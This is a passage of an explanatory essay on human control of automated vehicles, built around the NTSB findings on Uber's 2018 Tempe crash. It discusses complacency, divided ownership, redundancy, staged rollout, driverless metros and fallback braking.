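A company can also use an improvement in one component to justify removing another. Uber's cars originally carried two people, one to supervise the driving and one to make notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made taking notes much easier, gave both jobs to one person and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the tablet had simplified the task, but that removing the second person increased the demands on the first and took away a safeguard.

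More reliable automation gives people less reason to watch it. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. If engineers make dangerous failures ten times rarer but drivers become ten times more likely to miss one (50% instead of 5%), the number of uncaught failures stays the same. Part of the safety gain is likely to disappear, though there is no good evidence that attention falls by exactly this much.

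In 2016, Waymo's test drivers had to take over about once every 8,000 km, according to figures that Calvert and colleagues cite. Uber's had to take over about once every 1.6 km in early 2017. Staying ready for something that happens once in 8,000 km would be very hard, but unreliable automation does not guarantee attention either. The Tempe operator had to take over about 19 minutes before the crash and then went back to looking down.

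Similarly, making a hazard detector more sensitive can mean that drivers react to fewer hazards, because more false alarms make them less likely to respond to each warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the more sensitive setting detects 99 of every 100 hazards instead of 90, but increases false alarms from 100 to 2,000. If drivers then respond to 60% of warnings instead of 95%, they react to about 59 of every 100 hazards instead of 86.

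### Nobody owns all the parts

In Tempe, Volvo had built the car, Uber the automation and a third company the laser sensor. The city controlled the road's wide median, where decorative brickwork looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The nearest crosswalk was 116 m away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Investigators could not establish how the woman had reached the median, so the bricks may not have contributed to the crash. If they did, they were a hazard that neither Volvo nor Uber could have removed.

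Government responsibilities were also divided. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate their use on public roads. Neither the federal government nor Arizona had assessed Uber's system. The federal agency had no standards for automated driving and only invited companies to submit a safety self-assessment. Arizona required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, but this did not apply to Uber because its car had an operator.

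*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* describes a workshop in which 11 invited experts saw this kind of division as a general problem. They considered driving tests outdated and thought carmakers seemed to know too little about traffic systems and driver training. They also said that regulators interpreted vague policies differently and that competition was leading companies to make premature claims. The experts generally agreed on every point but did not prioritise the problems. Because the participants were few and all came from organisations with an interest in automated driving, the workshop is better evidence of which problems practitioners notice than of how common or serious those problems are.

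Divided ownership also affects who pays. If a road authority repaints its lane markings, it bears the cost but every carmaker benefits. If a carmaker develops a camera that can read worn markings, the authority can put off repainting. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other. The experts suggested that governments, manufacturers and researchers form groups around particular uses, such as trucking or public transport. This is sensible because a single bus route involves far fewer owners than all the roads a private car might use.

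### Some links have no formula

If engineers could describe mathematically how each component affects the others and the people concerned, they could calculate the best combination of repairs. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that such a description is not yet possible. Researchers can write equations for some links, such as how drivers learn, only by making assumptions. For others, such as how society's values change and influence which risks people accept, they cannot justify even an assumption. Calvert includes society in a framework for human control but deliberately leaves out society's complex dynamics.

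Uber's choice of a one-second braking pause implied a judgement of this kind about how many needless emergency stops were acceptable to avoid one late stop for a pedestrian. The people crossing the road had no say in that judgement.

The workshop's experts also noted that automated cars may cause kinds of accident that human drivers would not, and that it is unclear whether the public would accept such accidents even if there were fewer overall. A calculation that only adds up accidents depends on the assumption that people would. Engineers can avoid some of these calculations by treating certain requirements as fixed, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, but somebody still has to choose the distance.

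### Four ways to proceed

Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". If so, teams need ways to make progress without fixing everything.

| Approach | What it makes easier | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operational design domain | There are fewer components and interactions to check | The car is useful in fewer places |
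| Add redundancy | A weak part no longer has to limit the whole | More components, with more interactions |
| Introduce automation in stages | Conflicts appear while few people are exposed to them | Some stages may be harder for people than the last one |
| Analyse hazards across the whole system | Each organisation learns what the others rely on it to do | Whoever finds a problem may have no power to fix it |

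### What driverless metros can teach

Driverless metros are the best evidence for narrowing the domain. They have run since the 1980s without a known major accident caused primarily by their automation. At the end of 2018, 64 fully automated lines covered 1,026 km, and nearly a quarter of the world's metro systems had at least one such line, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) by UITP, the international association for public transport. Riyadh alone now has 176 km, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)*.

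Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* reports that the greatest risk to metro passengers comes from people getting onto the track. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reports that 85% of stations on automated lines have doors along the platform edge, which open only when a train is there. Because these doors keep people off the track, the train doesn't need to predict whether someone on the platform is about to step off.

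Metros also show that several components can be replaced at once. To convert an existing line, the operator has to upgrade the signalling, modify or replace the trains and protect the track at stations. International Railway Journal reports UITP's view that operators can recover the cost within a decade if they convert the line when the old equipment is due for replacement. Such a project is feasible because one organisation can plan the work on the track, trains and platforms together, whereas no organisation has the same power over a city's cars, drivers and streets.

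Other advantages of metros don't carry over to open roads. People need to cross streets, so a city can't put doors along every kerb. A train can't swerve, but stopping is usually safe because signals keep the next train at a distance. A car that stops in a traffic lane relies on the drivers behind to notice. The closest equivalents on the road are shuttles on separate lanes and, to a lesser degree, motorways that exclude pedestrians and cyclists.

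Lowering the speed also narrows the domain, and it works on ordinary streets. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile (1.6 km) loop and a top speed of 40 km/h, down from 72 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from 40 km/h and 29 m from 72 km/h. Uber also removed the one-second pause, and told the NTSB that this had not led to more false alarms at the lower speed. In the narrower domain, Uber no longer had to choose between braking late and braking unnecessarily, but a loop that short is only suitable for testing and does not yet provide a useful transport service.

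### Redundancy works only if the backup fails separately

Redundancy means that a second part can do the job if the first one fails. Calvert points out that meaningful human control theory does not currently include redundancy and argues that it should. The workshop experts also identified a lack of backups for human and technical failures as a major concern.

How much a backup helps depends on whether it fails at different times from the main system. If two systems each miss 5% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss 1 in 400 pedestrians (0.25%). If they always miss the same pedestrians, the combined miss rate stays at 5%.

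After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB considered these measures a beginning. The second person is only a partly independent backup, because both people sit through the same uneventful trip and each may rely on the other to watch. Volvo's emergency braking is more independent, since another company designed it for another purpose, but it shares some weaknesses with Uber's system because both use radar and cameras.

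Adding a backup to a system of 20 components also creates 20 new pairs of components that may interact, and one of these could cause another conflict over the brakes. A few well-separated backups are therefore probably more useful than many that overlap.

### What aviation can teach about stages

Aviation is the main example of introducing automation gradually. Calvert and colleagues give an accident rate of 1.08 per million flights and attribute it partly to small improvements made with pilots. They also credit systematic incident reporting, thorough training and support from control centres. Unmanned aircraft, which companies developed largely outside the established industry, have had about 100 times as many accidents as piloted general aircraft. Calvert and colleagues blame this mainly on poorly designed controls and displays. The comparison is not entirely fair, since designers may accept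 more crashes when nobody is on board.

Gradual change offers little protection if a new stage contains something its users don't know about. The pilots in the first Boeing Max crash, in 2018, did not know their aircraft had a new automatic control system. And pilots have an advantage over drivers, because they train for each type of aircraft.

Using the SAE levels as stages and moving up one at a time takes cars through the levels where people have the hardest job. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the term "unsafe valley of automation" for the range that begins when the driver's main task becomes monitoring. It would be safer to make the stages differ in place, speed and weather. For example, a company could run a shuttle that needs no driver on one slow route, then add a second route, and only later allow higher speeds.

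Deciding when to move to the next stage is difficult because serious failures are rare. Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if all of those trips had been automated and nobody had died, they would show only, at 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one death in 17,000 trips. At that rate, a service that provides 400,000 rides a week, as Waymo did in early 2026, could have up to 24 deaths a week. Before each new stage, a company therefore has to supplement trouble-free trips with deliberate tests of dangerous situations, such as a dummy crossing a dark road with a bicycle.

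### Analysing hazards across the whole system

Uber already knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, the hazard that led to the crash. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them. Yet the car's software did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

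An analysis of the whole system could have revealed this mismatch. It starts with a hazard, here a car hitting someone who crosses away from a crosswalk, and asks what each safeguard relies on:

1. The prediction software relies on perception to classify the person correctly and consistently.
2. The braking logic relies on the operator to brake in an emergency.
3. The alert relies on the operator to respond within a fraction of a second.
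4. The company's ban on phones relies on operators to obey it and on colleagues to report those who don't.

Writing the safeguards out like this shows that the last three all depend on the operators, whom Uber rarely checked. The team can then ask what would keep operators attentive and what would happen if they looked away, which is more useful than asking whether each part meets its own specification.

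The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, an approach well established in aviation. In such a system, a company writes down its safety policy, assesses risks, keeps checking whether its safeguards work, and trains its staff accordingly. At the time of the crash, Uber's automated driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. It later expected to need four to five years to put the full system in place.

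An analysis like this has to change whenever the car or its surroundings change, and it needs information that suppliers may want to keep secret. It also doesn't fix the problems it finds. If the analysis had identified the brickwork in Tempe as a hazard, Uber could only have asked the city to remove the bricks or kept its cars off that road.

The four approaches work best together. A team can first narrow the domain until it can analyse the remaining hazards, then add independent backups for the worst of them, and widen the domain in stages. Starting with a wide domain and adding backups after each crash would leave the team analysing hazards it could have avoided.

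### Would one reliable fallback be enough?

A manufacturer might reply that it doesn't need to fix every component if the car has one fallback that always works, such as braking to a safe stop. This is a strong reply, because the team could concentrate on the few components that the fallback needs instead of perfecting all 20.

In the Tempe crash, Uber's fallback was the operator, who was not reliable. An automatic safe stop would have been better only if something had triggered it in time. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a fallback triggered by a reported fault would never have started. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have worked because it monitors the road itself, without relying on the main system to report a problem.

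Engineers could also have the car slow down as a fallback whenever the software can't consistently classify an object. The software changed its classification of the woman several times within three seconds, so this rule could have started the braking well before the emergency. The car would also slow down for some plastic bags and bushes, but that would be easier to tolerate at 40 km/h than at 72.

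Even a good fallback loses much of its value if it shares weaknesses with the main system. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and the fallback catches 99% of them. One mistake then gets through every million kilometres. If 5% of the mistakes have a cause that also disables the fallback, such as glare that blinds both sets of cameras, one gets through about every 170,000 km. A team that relies on one fallback therefore has to look for everything the fallback shares with the rest of the car, including sensors, power supply, software and brakes.

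A fallback that prevents collisions also does little for people's other reasons. It would not stop a car from following a cyclist too closely for several minutes, or from driving slowly into a lane that road workers want to keep empty. The manufacturer's reply gives a convincing reason to build and test an independent fallback before perfecting everything else. But the rest of the car still has to respond to those reasons, and somebody still has to know when the fallback won't work.
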